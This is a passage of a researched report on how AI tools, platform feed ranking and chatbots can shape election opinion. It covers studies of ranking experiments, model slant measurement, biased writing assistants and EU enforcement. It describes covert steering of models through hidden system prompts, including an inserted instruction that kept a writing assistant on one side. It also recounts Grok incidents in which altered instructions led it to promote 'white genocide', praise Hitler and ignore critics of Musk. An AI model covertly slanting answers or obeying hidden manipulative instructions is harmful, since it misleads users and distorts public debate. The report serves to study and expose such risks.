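Public efforts to detect operations have also shrunk. Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) describes how the US government dismantled centres that tracked foreign campaigns. DiMolfetta's *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (2026) found weaker cooperation between federal agencies, states and companies in the weeks before the vote. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta set up election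 units that filled part of the gap. X announced in mid-October that it had suspended more than 13,000 accounts linked to suspected operations by Russia, Iran and China. With fewer people watching, an apparently quiet election is weaker evidence that few operations took place.

Corrections were also patchy. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that the monitoring company NewsGuard checked 189 posts on X that spread false claims about the midterms and found that only 13 carried a Community Note, a correction that users write and rate. X shows a note only when contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, and notes on partisan claims rarely get that agreement. One false post about voting hours in Dallas stayed up for seven months without a note and collected more than 270,000 views.

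Slow effects may also escape measurement. Suppose a steady stream of fakes lowers trust in elections by $g$ points a month, and a fraction $f$ of the accumulated loss fades each month. The loss then levels off at

$$L = \frac{g}{f}$$

With invented values of 0.2 points for $g$ and 10% for $f$, trust ends up 2 points lower. A one-month study would have to detect a drop of 0.2 points, far inside the 3-point margin calculated above. Saifuddin Ahmed of Nanyang Technological University told CNA that this kind of erosion worries him more than changed votes. He also pointed out that fakes make it easier to dismiss real evidence as fabricated.

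Fakes may slowly erode trust in institutions, but hardly any result could count against this claim. Trust also falls because of scandals, recessions and what politicians say, so a decline alone doesn't show how much the fakes contributed. If everybody sees some fakes, there is also no unexposed group for comparison. People who believe in slow effects need to say how large an effect they expect and where it should show up first.

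### The interests of those who count

Nearly everyone who reports on these operations has something to gain from what they report. OpenAI's June report that Chinese operators were stirring up opposition to data centres is especially awkward because the company needs data centres, which Foreign Policy called a lightning rod in the midterms. The report could make ordinary opponents look like dupes. OpenAI somewhat reduced that risk by acknowledging that worries about electricity prices are genuine and that the campaign had no meaningful spread. Outsiders can't fully check the company's attribution of the campaign to China because the evidence includes private ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI also rates misuse of its product on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised before joining the company to investigate such operations.

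A developer also has an incentive to report many banned propagandists, which suggests that its safety team is working, and to give their operations low scores on the scale, which suggests that its product did little harm. OpenAI would have found it harder to publish a case in which ChatGPT had swung an election.

Monitoring firms such as Cyabra, Graphika and Alethea sell protection against fake accounts, so a bigger threat helps their business. Platforms have the opposite incentive because advertisers pay for human attention. In 2022 Twitter put false or spam accounts at under 5% of its daily active users, while Cyabra estimated that 13.7% of profiles were inauthentic (The Straits Times, *Fake US election-related accounts proliferating on X, study says*). Part of the gap arises because Twitter's figure covers only daily active users, and many fake profiles aren't active every day. The rest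 depends on how each company defines a fake account, and both had a commercial interest in that definition.

Cyabra's figure of 99.8% deserves extra weight because it goes against the company's own interest, making the networks it discovered look unimportant. Researchers could test the claim properly by repeating the 2016 design, surveying the same people before and after an election and recording every post their feeds showed them. They would depend on the platforms for the viewing data. Saifuddin called that dependence "problematic" because a platform can refuse or choose which data to share.

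## How feed ranking affects opinion and what a platform owner can do with it

Outside operators mostly fail because few people see their posts. A platform owner doesn't have that problem, since the platform's software decides what every user sees. Experiments on X have found that ranking can move some political attitudes by a few points, and that users keep following accounts they found through it. The evidence that any owner has deliberately used ranking for political ends is much weaker, mainly because outsiders can't see how the software treats each account.

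### How software orders a feed

Each time someone opens a ranked feed, the software goes through roughly five steps. The platform's owner could intervene at any of them without writing a post or running a fake account.

| Step | What the software does | What an owner could change |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Collects posts from accounts the user follows and from strangers | Which strangers it draws on |
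| Predictions | Estimates how likely the user is to react to each post in various ways | Which data the predicting model learns from |
| Score | Multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results | The weights, or a boost for chosen accounts |
| Filters | Drops posts that the user has seen, has blocked or that break the rules | How strict a rule is, and for whom |
| Final order | Sorts the remaining posts and inserts adverts | Which posts get a fixed place |

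*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) estimates that about half the posts in a user's timeline on X come from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the owner's choice of which of those accounts to show matters a great deal.

The score is the weighted sum from the first section, which a platform can multiply by a boost for particular accounts:

$$\text{score} = b \times \text{weighted sum}$$

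The boost $b$ is 1 for an ordinary account and higher for a favoured one. In the first section's example, post B outranked post A by 0.24 to 0.10. A boost of 2.5 for A's author would raise A to 0.25 and put it first, without changing anyone else's score.

X openly sells extra visibility for replies. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, quotes the European Commission's finding that paying subscribers get this boost and that more expensive subscriptions give a larger one. People who run fake accounts can buy it too.

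The European Commission preliminarily found in November 2026 that TikTok's feed gives more weight to viewing time than to users' requests to see less of something, according to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations*. The Commission suggested that TikTok could stop using viewing time as a signal.

Changing the ranking weights is an imprecise way to serve a political purpose. An owner who raises the penalty for "not interested" responses to bury attacks on a mayor also demotes attacks on the mayor's rivals. Boosting chosen accounts is more precise, and so is using a language model to rank every post by its content. Until recently, it was impractical to do this for every post on a large platform.

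### Turning the algorithm off and on

To measure the effects of feed ranking, Guess and colleagues replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' ranked feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first, during the 2020 US election. Science published the large study, conducted with Meta's cooperation, in 2023 as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* Users with chronological feeds saw a substantially different mix of political content and used the platforms less actively, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

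Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that this design could miss the effect, because accounts that the algorithm has led someone to follow stay in her feed after it is turned off. To test this, they needed people who weren't using the algorithm, so they could turn it on. X had such users because it let people choose between a ranked and a chronological feed.

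In July 2023, the researchers recruited active American X users through the survey company YouGov, without help from X. About 76% were using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. The figures below are differences, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and people who stayed on the same one.

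| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritises issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the figures in the "on" column are statistically significant, unlike those in the "off" column, none of which are. The "off" comparison had about three times as many people (3,759 against 1,206), so it would probably have detected a reverse effect of the same size.

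Turning the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. That would be 3.6 points on a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 30, the value assumed in the earlier margin-of-error example. A persuasive AI in the British expert contest moved people about four times as far in one conversation, but the organizers had to pay people to talk politics, whereas these users saw the ranked feed during their usual daily use of the platform.

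The algorithm changed the sources of posts in the feed more than their political leaning. Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to save the first 100 posts that some participants would see under each setting. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, and both had about twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% of the chronological feed to 11.3% of the ranked one, while posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

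Republicans and independents seem to have accounted for most of the attitude change, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. Yet the conservative share of the political posts they saw rose only from 52.4% to 54.2%. Such a small increase makes it more plausible that the effect came through the accounts people chose to follow. People newly exposed to the algorithm started to follow conservative activists. By the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

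The asymmetry could also come from differences between the groups of users. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news, and they may also have differed in ways that nobody recorded, such as wanting to control what they see. Reweighting the sample to make the groups alike on the recorded traits didn't change the result, but it can't correct for unrecorded ones.

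### Moving only the hostile posts

Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on party loyalty or on affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the opposing party. A more targeted change to the feed did alter affective polarisation in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025). The researchers left X's algorithm running and changed the position of one kind of post, using a browser extension that EurekAlert! compares to an ad blocker. The extension intercepts X's feed before it reaches the screen and reorders it without the company's permission.

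According to their 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, a language model picked out the political posts and checked each for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. Such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the experiment changed anything.

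The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X in July and August 2024. After three days with a normal feed, some spent a week with the extension pushing hostile posts far down. Others spent a week with it adding hostile posts that matched their own politics. Each change had its own control group. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), feelings towards the other party became 2.1 points warmer when hostile posts were pushed down and 2.5 points colder when they were added. Both confidence intervals come close to zero.

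Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with about three years of change in American polarisation. The comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is, because national averages move slowly. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the shifts lasted. Participants were less angry and sad while reading the calmer feed, but that difference had disappeared by the final survey.

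For a platform owner, the most useful finding may be how well demotion works. "We didn't remove anything," Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News, and a participant who scrolled far enough would still reach the hostile posts. Even so, people in the reduced-hostility group saw 91% fewer of them than the control group did. The median participant saw 94 posts a day, so most were unlikely to reach a post several hundred places down. About three-quarters of participants said the extension made no difference to their experience. Demotion may also draw fewer complaints of censorship than removal, because users whose posts drop 300 places may just think the posts weren't very good.

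The reordering also did not significantly change how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reshared posts. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that any effect on engagement would be small, which would mean that an owner could make a feed more or less hostile without losing much business. But their data are too noisy to settle this. Participants who saw added hostility reshared 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in the control group, and even that doubling was not statistically significant.

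### Why the results differ

The three experiments contradict each other less than they appear to. On both Meta's platforms and X, turning off an established algorithm did not change political attitudes. Turning one on has been tested only on X, so an effect may have appeared in 2023 but not in 2020 because the algorithm was switched on rather than off. The platform may also explain the difference, since X in 2023 had a different owner, different users and more political content than Facebook in 2020. Finding out would require repeating the switch-on experiment on another platform.

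In one experiment on X, the platform's algorithm changed the partisan balance of the feed only slightly, but for seven weeks, long enough for people to follow new accounts. In the other, a browser extension hid nearly all of one kind of inflammatory content for a single week. These differences plausibly explain why the first experiment affected opinions on current events and the second affected feelings about the other party, which Gauthier and colleagues describe as hard to shift in a short time.

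Studies in which people quit a platform fit this explanation. Gauthier and colleagues point out that temporarily quitting Facebook in 2018 reduced polarisation, but turning off the feed ranking in 2020 did not. People who quit also stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow.

An owner could not simply repeat the 2023 effect, because most users are already on the ranked feed. He would have to change what the feed promotes, and none of these experiments tested a deliberate tilt towards a party or candidate. If such a tilt moved users by 2 points and the platform reached 20% of adults (both figures are invented), average opinion would move by 0.4 points. That is about three times the immediate effect of AI conversations with 1% of the population. The owner's advantage over other persuaders is that he can reach many people at almost no cost.

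### The evidence about Elon Musk's account

Musk endorsed Donald Trump on 13 July 2024. Graham and Andrejevic (2024), two Australian media researchers, compared engagement with his account before and after that date against engagement with other prominent political accounts, including those of Tucker Carlson, Bernie Sanders and Kamala Harris. Their data run from January to late October.

| Measure | Increase for Musk | Increase for the other accounts |
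|---|---|---|
| Views | 138% | 57% |
| Reposts | 238% | 152% |
| Likes | 186% | 130% |

Iyer (2024), in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*, explains the method. A statistical test looked for the date on which engagement departed from its past average, and found one that coincided with the endorsement. The researchers then used a "difference in differences", which subtracts the change everyone experienced:

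$$\text{extra} = (\text{Musk}_{\text{after}} - \text{Musk}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{others}_{\text{after}} - \text{others}_{\text{before}})$$

In percentage terms, Musk's views grew by 81 points more than those of the comparison accounts.

This would show favouritism only if Musk's engagement would otherwise have grown at the same rate as everyone else's. That is hard to believe after 13 July 2024, when a gunman tried to kill Trump and Musk endorsed him shortly afterwards. The endorsement gave millions of Trump's supporters a new reason to read Musk, but not Harris or Sanders.

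The table contains weak evidence in the other direction. Likes per view rose by about 46% for the comparison accounts ($2.30/1.57$) but by only about 20% for Musk ($2.86/2.38$). Software showing his posts to people who cared less about them could explain the smaller rise, but so could curious newcomers.

The evidence that the platform helped Musk's party is weaker. Graham and Andrejevic also compared five popular Republican accounts with five Democratic ones, using 56,184 posts. The Republican accounts gained more views after mid-July, but reposts showed no significant partisan difference. According to Iyer, they did not find the same compelling evidence of bias for the Republican accounts as for Musk's own.

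There is better evidence that Musk is willing to interfere for his own benefit. Graham and Andrejevic recount reports that in 2023 he had about 80 engineers boost his posts after a Super Bowl tweet by President Biden outperformed his own. He seemed to confirm this by posting a picture of a woman labelled "Elon's tweets" force-feeding another labelled "Twitter". If the reports are right, the company can raise one account's reach on request. Musk's motive seems to have been vanity, but an owner could use the same mechanism to promote a candidate.

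The conservative lean that Gauthier and colleagues measured does not prove political intent either. They cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Musk bought the platform. An algorithm designed only to maximise reactions could favour one party because its activists write posts that get more reactions. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who read Graham and Andrejevic's paper, told Iyer that the pattern could be intentional or "a quirk of a warped algorithm".

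Outside audits can neither prove nor rule out that an owner has manipulated the feed. A 5% boost for a few hundred friendly accounts would be lost in the normal variation of engagement. To find out, investigators would need dated records of every change to the ranking weights and boosts, or testimony from the engineers who made those changes.

### When the platform's owner also builds the model

X and xAI have the same controlling owner. According to Fabbri, the Commission said in a December 2025 decision that X's European company is wholly owned by X Holdings Corp., which is wholly owned by X.AI Holdings Corp., whose majority shareholder is Musk. The Commission addressed the decision to Musk personally as well as to the three companies. The structure seems to have changed since. A July 2026 headline from the financial news service Newsquawk, *European Commission says accepted X’s (SPCX)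 action plan*, attached a stock ticker to X that suggests a listed group built around SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, though a ticker doesn't show who holds which shares.

Other companies besides Musk's both own a social platform and develop AI. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram and trains its own models, Google owns YouTube and makes Gemini, and TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, trains language models. Musk differs in that he both controls the business himself and campaigns openly for a party.

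A platform that owns a leading model can use it to rank posts by their meaning. Piccardi and colleagues had to rerank posts from outside the platform, using a browser extension that delayed the feed by about three seconds when a user first opened it. They could add only posts that had already appeared in other participants' feeds. A platform owner has access to every post and can run the model before anyone opens the app. A classifier that demotes hostile posts could also demote criticism of a company or a candidate if someone changed its instructions.

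The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* raises the possibility that political bias in newer versions of Grok could carry over into X's ranking model, which is derived from Grok. This is worth checking, but the ranking model predicts whether someone will like a post, and changing how the chatbot answers political questions need not change those predictions.

AI also does much of the moderation on large platforms, and here too a single change can affect millions of posts. Meta says it has taken down more than 159 million scam adverts since last year, 92% of them before anyone reported them, according to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*. People could hardly have reviewed that many by hand. Yet the European Commission's preliminary findings, which Meta rejects, say the company can't automatically detect fake accounts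 that run such adverts in bulk. Moderating at this scale therefore doesn't guarantee that a platform catches what matters, and outsiders have little way to tell whether it missed something by mistake or chose to leave it up.

### Users and advertisers

Users who distrust a platform's owner can leave, but they lose touch with the people who stay. Iyer reports that more than 700,000 people moved to Bluesky, a rival platform, in the weeks around the 2024 election, a small number compared with the 200 million followers of Musk's own account. Departures may also do little to limit the owner's influence. Musk's political opponents had the most reason to leave X, but Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm hardly changed Democrats' views. It did seem to affect Republicans and independents, who had less reason to leave.

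Advertisers can stop buying ads on a platform that embarrasses them or loses its audience. A subtle political tilt in the feed may do neither, especially if engagement stays the same, as it did in the reranking experiment. A boycott also works only on an owner who needs the money. Musk spent more than $200 million helping to elect Trump, according to Iyer, so he may be willing to lose some advertising revenue for political ends.

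### Europe's Digital Services Act

The most developed legal check is the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA). It requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to elections, and to give researchers access to public data. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The law does not require a feed to be politically neutral, so regulators would treat an owner's favouritism mainly as a risk the platform failed to assess or reduce.

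In early December 2026 the main cases that bear on ranking and AI stood as follows.

| Company | Subject | State |
|---|---|---|
| X | Misleading checkmarks, advert archive, researchers' access to data | €120 million fine in December 2025; X is carrying out a plan on the last two |
| X | Illegal content, information manipulation and ranking | Open since December 2023, wider since January 2026, no fine |
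| X | Risks from Grok | Open since January 2026 |
| TikTok | Feed that keeps recommending harmful material | Preliminary finding in November 2026 |
| Meta | Addictive design, children's safety, researchers' access, scam adverts | Preliminary findings |

The fine was the first under the law. The Commission imposed it because X gave its "verified" checkmark to anonymous subscribers, with human reviews that averaged 53 to 79 seconds per account, and because X kept an inadequate archive of adverts and obstructed researchers. The fine did not concern how X ranks posts. The News International's *EU to extend investigation into Grok, X recommenders' systems under DSA* (2026) puts the sum at about $140 million, less than Musk spent on the 2024 election.

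Access to data may restrain an owner more than the fine does, because it would let outsiders repeat audits like Graham and Andrejevic's with complete records. Graham and Andrejevic could not be sure they had every post, since X had restricted researchers' access after Musk took over. On 16 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix this. *EU Commission accepts X action plan to address bloc's digital rules breaches* (Pala, 2026) reports that X will give eligible researchers free and timely access through its programming interface and stop forbidding them to collect public data from the site automatically.

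X has six months to carry out the plan, until mid-January 2027, and must then submit an independent audit. The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance* reports that the board of national regulators judged the plan insufficient in June and that the Commission then clarified several points X must take into account. Even if X complies fully, public data would show only what people posted and how many reacted, not the ranking weights, the boosts or what each user's feed contained.

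The Grok case tests whether platforms can be trusted to assess their own risks. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users used Grok to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexual images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, although it was part of the platform. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that if the European Commission can't secure real consequences for plainly illegal content, it will struggle with contested harms such as disinformation. A feed ranked to favour one side would be even harder to act against, since every post in it might be lawful.

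Politics also affects enforcement. The US administration has pressed Europe to weaken it, and the Commission has been reluctant to publicise its own case. In *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*, Alaphilippe (2026) says his organisation, EU DisinfoLab, asked for the decision behind the fine, and the US House of Representatives released it before the Commission did. The Commission later argued that publishing such decisions could make companies less willing to cooperate. Its investigation of X's ranking, which now covers the Grok-based system, has been open for three years.

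## How chatbots and AI answers can shift what people believe

A platform owner mostly rearranges what other people have posted, while a developer's model writes the answer, usually in private, for someone who came with a question. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026, and many people who never open a chatbot read AI-written summaries above their search results. In an AAPC Foundation survey of American voters before the midterms, reported by The Standard (2026), only 1% considered AI their most credible source of election information, but one in five planned to use it to research a race on their ballot. About twice as many had already received election details from an AI search summary.

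Developers therefore already have the audience that Chen and colleagues had to recruit through paid adverts, although most conversations with their chatbots have nothing to do with politics.

### Where a developer can shape an answer

A developer chooses the text a model learns from, including the mix of languages and sources, and can also change the model's politics later, in post-training. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) describes experiments in which models debated with users over several turns. The models were more likely to adopt the position of a left-leaning user than that of a right-leaning one. Training the models on different political material changed this pattern substantially, so the lean isn't a fixed property of the technology.

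Giving a model hidden instructions is much cheaper than training it. Developers usually put text called a system prompt before whatever the user types, and the user doesn't normally see it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, used this method to build a writing assistant whose suggestions argued for or against social media. At first, the suggestions switched sides when a writer argued strongly for the opposite view. The team fixed this by inserting a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. After that, 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested took the intended side. The team had also tried extra training, which worked less consistently.

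A chatbot that searches the web can favor one political side through the sources it chooses. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) describes left-leaning and right-leaning fact-checkers built from the same model, GPT 5.1. Each could search only news sites of one political leaning and was told to convey that side's principles. Such a chatbot can cite only real, accurate articles and still leave out the other side's arguments.

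A model is also slanted if it declines awkward questions about one party but answers them about the other, even if every sentence it writes is fair. Versions of the same model can differ widely in how often they decline. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave three versions of GPT-3.5 a standard political questionnaire. The neutral version declined to take a stance on 76% of the questions, the conservative version on 6% and the liberal version on none.

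### How researchers measure model slant

Political questionnaires can be an unreliable test of model slant, a consistent lean on contested questions, because a model's answers can change with the wording of a question or the order of the options. Models may also adapt their answers to the person who seems to be asking, so the results may partly reflect who gave the test.

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) instead asked Americans to judge the slant of AI answers. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had people compare pairs of answers without seeing the models' names. The study collected 180,126 judgments from 10,007 people (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). On 18 of the 30 questions, raters saw nearly all the models as leaning left (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan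 Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). Republicans saw a stronger lean, but Democrats also saw one in models from seven of the eight companies. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, which were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, never asked a political question. They had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people, in up to six languages. In a new conversation, the same model then read its own description and rated how favourable the writer seemed towards the person, from very negative (0) to very positive (1). The researchers had tagged each person with political positions, such as environmentalism or nationalisation, so they could average the ratings for each tag. To compare regions, they calculated

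$$\text{lean} = \left(r_{\text{region, tag}} - r_{\text{all, tag}}\right) - g$$

Here $r$ is an average rating and $g$ is the region's average gap over all tags. Subtracting $g$ removes any general tendency to give higher ratings. Suppose one region's models rate environmentalists 0.70, models everywhere rate them 0.62, and the region's models rate all groups 0.03 higher on average. Their lean towards environmentalists is then $0.70 - 0.62 - 0.03 = 0.05$.

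Models from different countries differed widely, mostly in unsurprising ways. American models working in English were more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models working in Chinese were more favorable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. Both the language used and the model's country of origin affected the results. One weakness of the method is that a model may rate a slanted description as neutral when the slant matches its own.

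The two studies contradict each other on American models. Buyl and colleagues found Google's Gemini the most favourable to progressive figures and Grok the least, with OpenAI's model close to Grok. In the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, OpenAI leaned furthest left, followed by Musk's xAI, and Google looked nearly neutral. The studies used different tasks, and probably different model versions. Describing a politician warmly also differs from arguing for a policy. A single slant score for a company should therefore carry little weight.

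The xAI result also fits poorly with the idea that a model simply takes on its owner's politics. Musk had campaigned for Trump and promoted Grok as unbiased, yet both Republicans and Democrats thought his company's models leaned left. Buyl and colleagues did not try to establish what causes the differences they found. There is better evidence that models reflect the countries they come from than that they reflect the individual companies that make them.

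### What counts as neutral

One question in the survey was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. Harrison quotes an answer from an Alibaba model that favoured abolition on the grounds that human life is always valuable, and that left out victims' families and deterrence. A Google model instructed to be neutral gave strong arguments on both sides and noted that Americans disagree. Raters found answers like the second one less biased and higher in quality.

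That approach suits questions about values, but on questions of fact, giving both sides equal space can mislead. An accurate answer may also look biased to people who believe otherwise. Hall himself called neutrality "not a panacea", and pointed out that a cautious answer can favour existing law, since it gives nobody a reason to change it.

Even an answer with no intended lean can change people's opinions. In a study by Fisher and colleagues, a neutral model shifted both Democrats and Republicans to the left on two obscure subjects, multifamily housing and the Lacey Act, a wildlife law from 1900. Perhaps a plain description of the law makes it sound sensible. If so, a developer can't avoid influencing people just by instructing its model not to give opinions.

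Buyl and colleagues reject neutrality as a goal. They cite philosophers who argue that every idea of the neutral centre belongs to some culture or ideology, and they prefer a variety of openly different models. Their practical objection, which I think is stronger than the philosophical one, is that whoever defines neutrality in law can use the definition against opponents. The Trump administration has demanded AI free from ideological bias, but Hall noted in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration had not explained how to define or measure such bias.

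### Whether slanted answers move people

Fisher and colleagues tested this with 299 American Democrats and Republicans. Each person talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without knowing that it might be slanted. In one task, they gave an opinion on little-known political subjects, used the chatbot to learn more, and gave their opinion again. Most treated it like a search engine. In 81% of first messages, they asked what the subject was, and only about 6% of participants asked for the model's view.

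The slanted versions shifted opinions more than the neutral one did in five of the eight combinations of party, subject and slant. When Democrats discussed a conservative cause with the conservative model, the odds of a larger shift to the right were about 2.7 times as high as with the neutral model (a regression coefficient of 0.98, converted to odds as $e^{0.98}$). Two of the three combinations without an effect involved liberal causes, on which the neutral model had already moved people to the left.

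In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. They submitted a budget, discussed it with the model and submitted a final version. The table gives the average change in each service's share, in percentage points, for people who talked to a model from the other side.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
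| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

All of these changes except the last are statistically significant. The three versions used similar persuasion techniques, but the conservative one talked more about security and the liberal one more about fairness. The budgets were imaginary and the subjects unfamiliar, so people had little reason to resist. The researchers also measured opinions only once, straight afterwards.

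*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found that chatbots arguing from political values changed the attitudes of its 336 participants overall. The conversations suggest that moderates were the easiest to convince, while people with extreme views sometimes resisted when the chatbot disagreed with them.

### Writing assistants

A model can also influence someone who hasn't asked it anything. Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 Americans write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Two groups wrote with an AI assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and a control group wrote without help. The assistant was set up to favour social media in one group and to criticise it in the other. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good.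 In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group.

Laziness explains part of the assistant's effect on the posts, since people who finished quickly followed it more. But people who spent four to six minutes on five sentences also followed it, and participants wrote an average of 63% of their sentences without its help. Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

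*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a larger follow-up published in Science Advances in March 2026, reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, whose attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, so the effect extends to questions on which people have settled views.

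*Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that people writing with an AI assistant spent less effort searching their memory for ideas and more on judging and extending the ideas it suggested. They may then never think of an argument that the assistant doesn't suggest. They experience the resulting opinion as their own, which would explain why so few people notice any influence.

### Whether warnings help

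The evidence on warnings looks contradictory. Mor Naaman, who worked on both writing-assistant projects, told Scientific American that his team had warned people before or after the task that the AI was biased, and that "nothing helped". In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, 54% of people who used a slanted model recognised the slant, and their views shifted about as much as those of people who didn't. That comparison is weak because the sample was small and the experiment didn't randomise who noticed the slant.

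Warnings did work in conversations where the model openly argued a case. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short general warning before the conversation gave people some protection. The experiment described earlier, in which warnings weakened ChatGPT's corrections (*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*), gave some of its 2,144 participants a more pointed message, with a photograph of Sam Altman and a politician from the party they opposed.

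The type of influence may explain the difference. Someone who knows that an argument comes from a biased source can discount it, but it is harder to discount an idea suggested to her while she is writing her own sentence. No experiment has directly compared the two types of influence.

### When Grok's instructions changed

Grok replies publicly to users who tag it on X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had made similar claims. X users noticed within hours, and xAI stopped the replies within about a day. The company said someone had changed the bot's instructions without authorisation at around 3:15 a.m. on 14 May to make it give a particular response on a political topic. It did not name the person, but promised to publish Grok's instructions, require a review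 of changes and have staff monitor the bot at all hours.

In early July, xAI added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Users spread screenshots at once, and xAI deleted posts, removed the line and stopped the bot from replying in text. In an apology four days later, xAI mainly blamed another change, which had restored old instructions for 16 hours. Those instructions told the bot to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to worry about offending people.

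These cases show that a model's public answers can be changed without retraining it. A few sentences of instructions affected Grok's replies across the whole platform. The method is also imprecise. In the July case, the attempt to make Grok blunter led it to praise Hitler, which xAI presumably didn't intend.

People discovered Grok's replies quickly because they were public and outrageous enough to share. If a chatbot privately gave each user three good arguments for one side and two for the other, users would have little reason to share its answers, and the bias could be harder to detect. In February 2025, Grok's instructions included a line to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Users found the line because Grok revealed its instructions when asked, and xAI removed it and blamed an employee. In July, users of the new Grok 4 saw it looking up Musk's opinions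 before answering contested questions, because the app displayed its searches. Both cases might have gone unnoticed for much longer if the product had hidden its instructions and searches.

No one measured whether any of these episodes changed what people believed. They are evidence that a company can alter its chatbot's answers, and the ones that became public probably damaged trust in Grok more than they spread anyone's views.

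### Who decides what a model will argue for

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that a company can favour one side by choosing which positions its models will argue for, even if both sides have equal access. If two campaigns, for and against rent control, hired the same model, the supplier could refuse to serve one of them, but that campaign would complain publicly. The supplier could instead make the model write shorter and slower replies for that side. In the expert contest, a restriction of this kind reduced the AI's effect by about 4 points per conversation, and a campaign using the restricted model might just conclude that its case was unpopular.

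A well-run campaign can get around this by testing several companies' models on small groups of voters and keeping whichever works best, or by running an open-weight model that no supplier can restrict. The argument is more convincing when applied to ordinary users, who rarely ask several chatbots the same question.

Competition protects them only if the models lean in different directions. The average shift across all users is

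$$\text{average shift} = \sum_i s_i \, d_i$$

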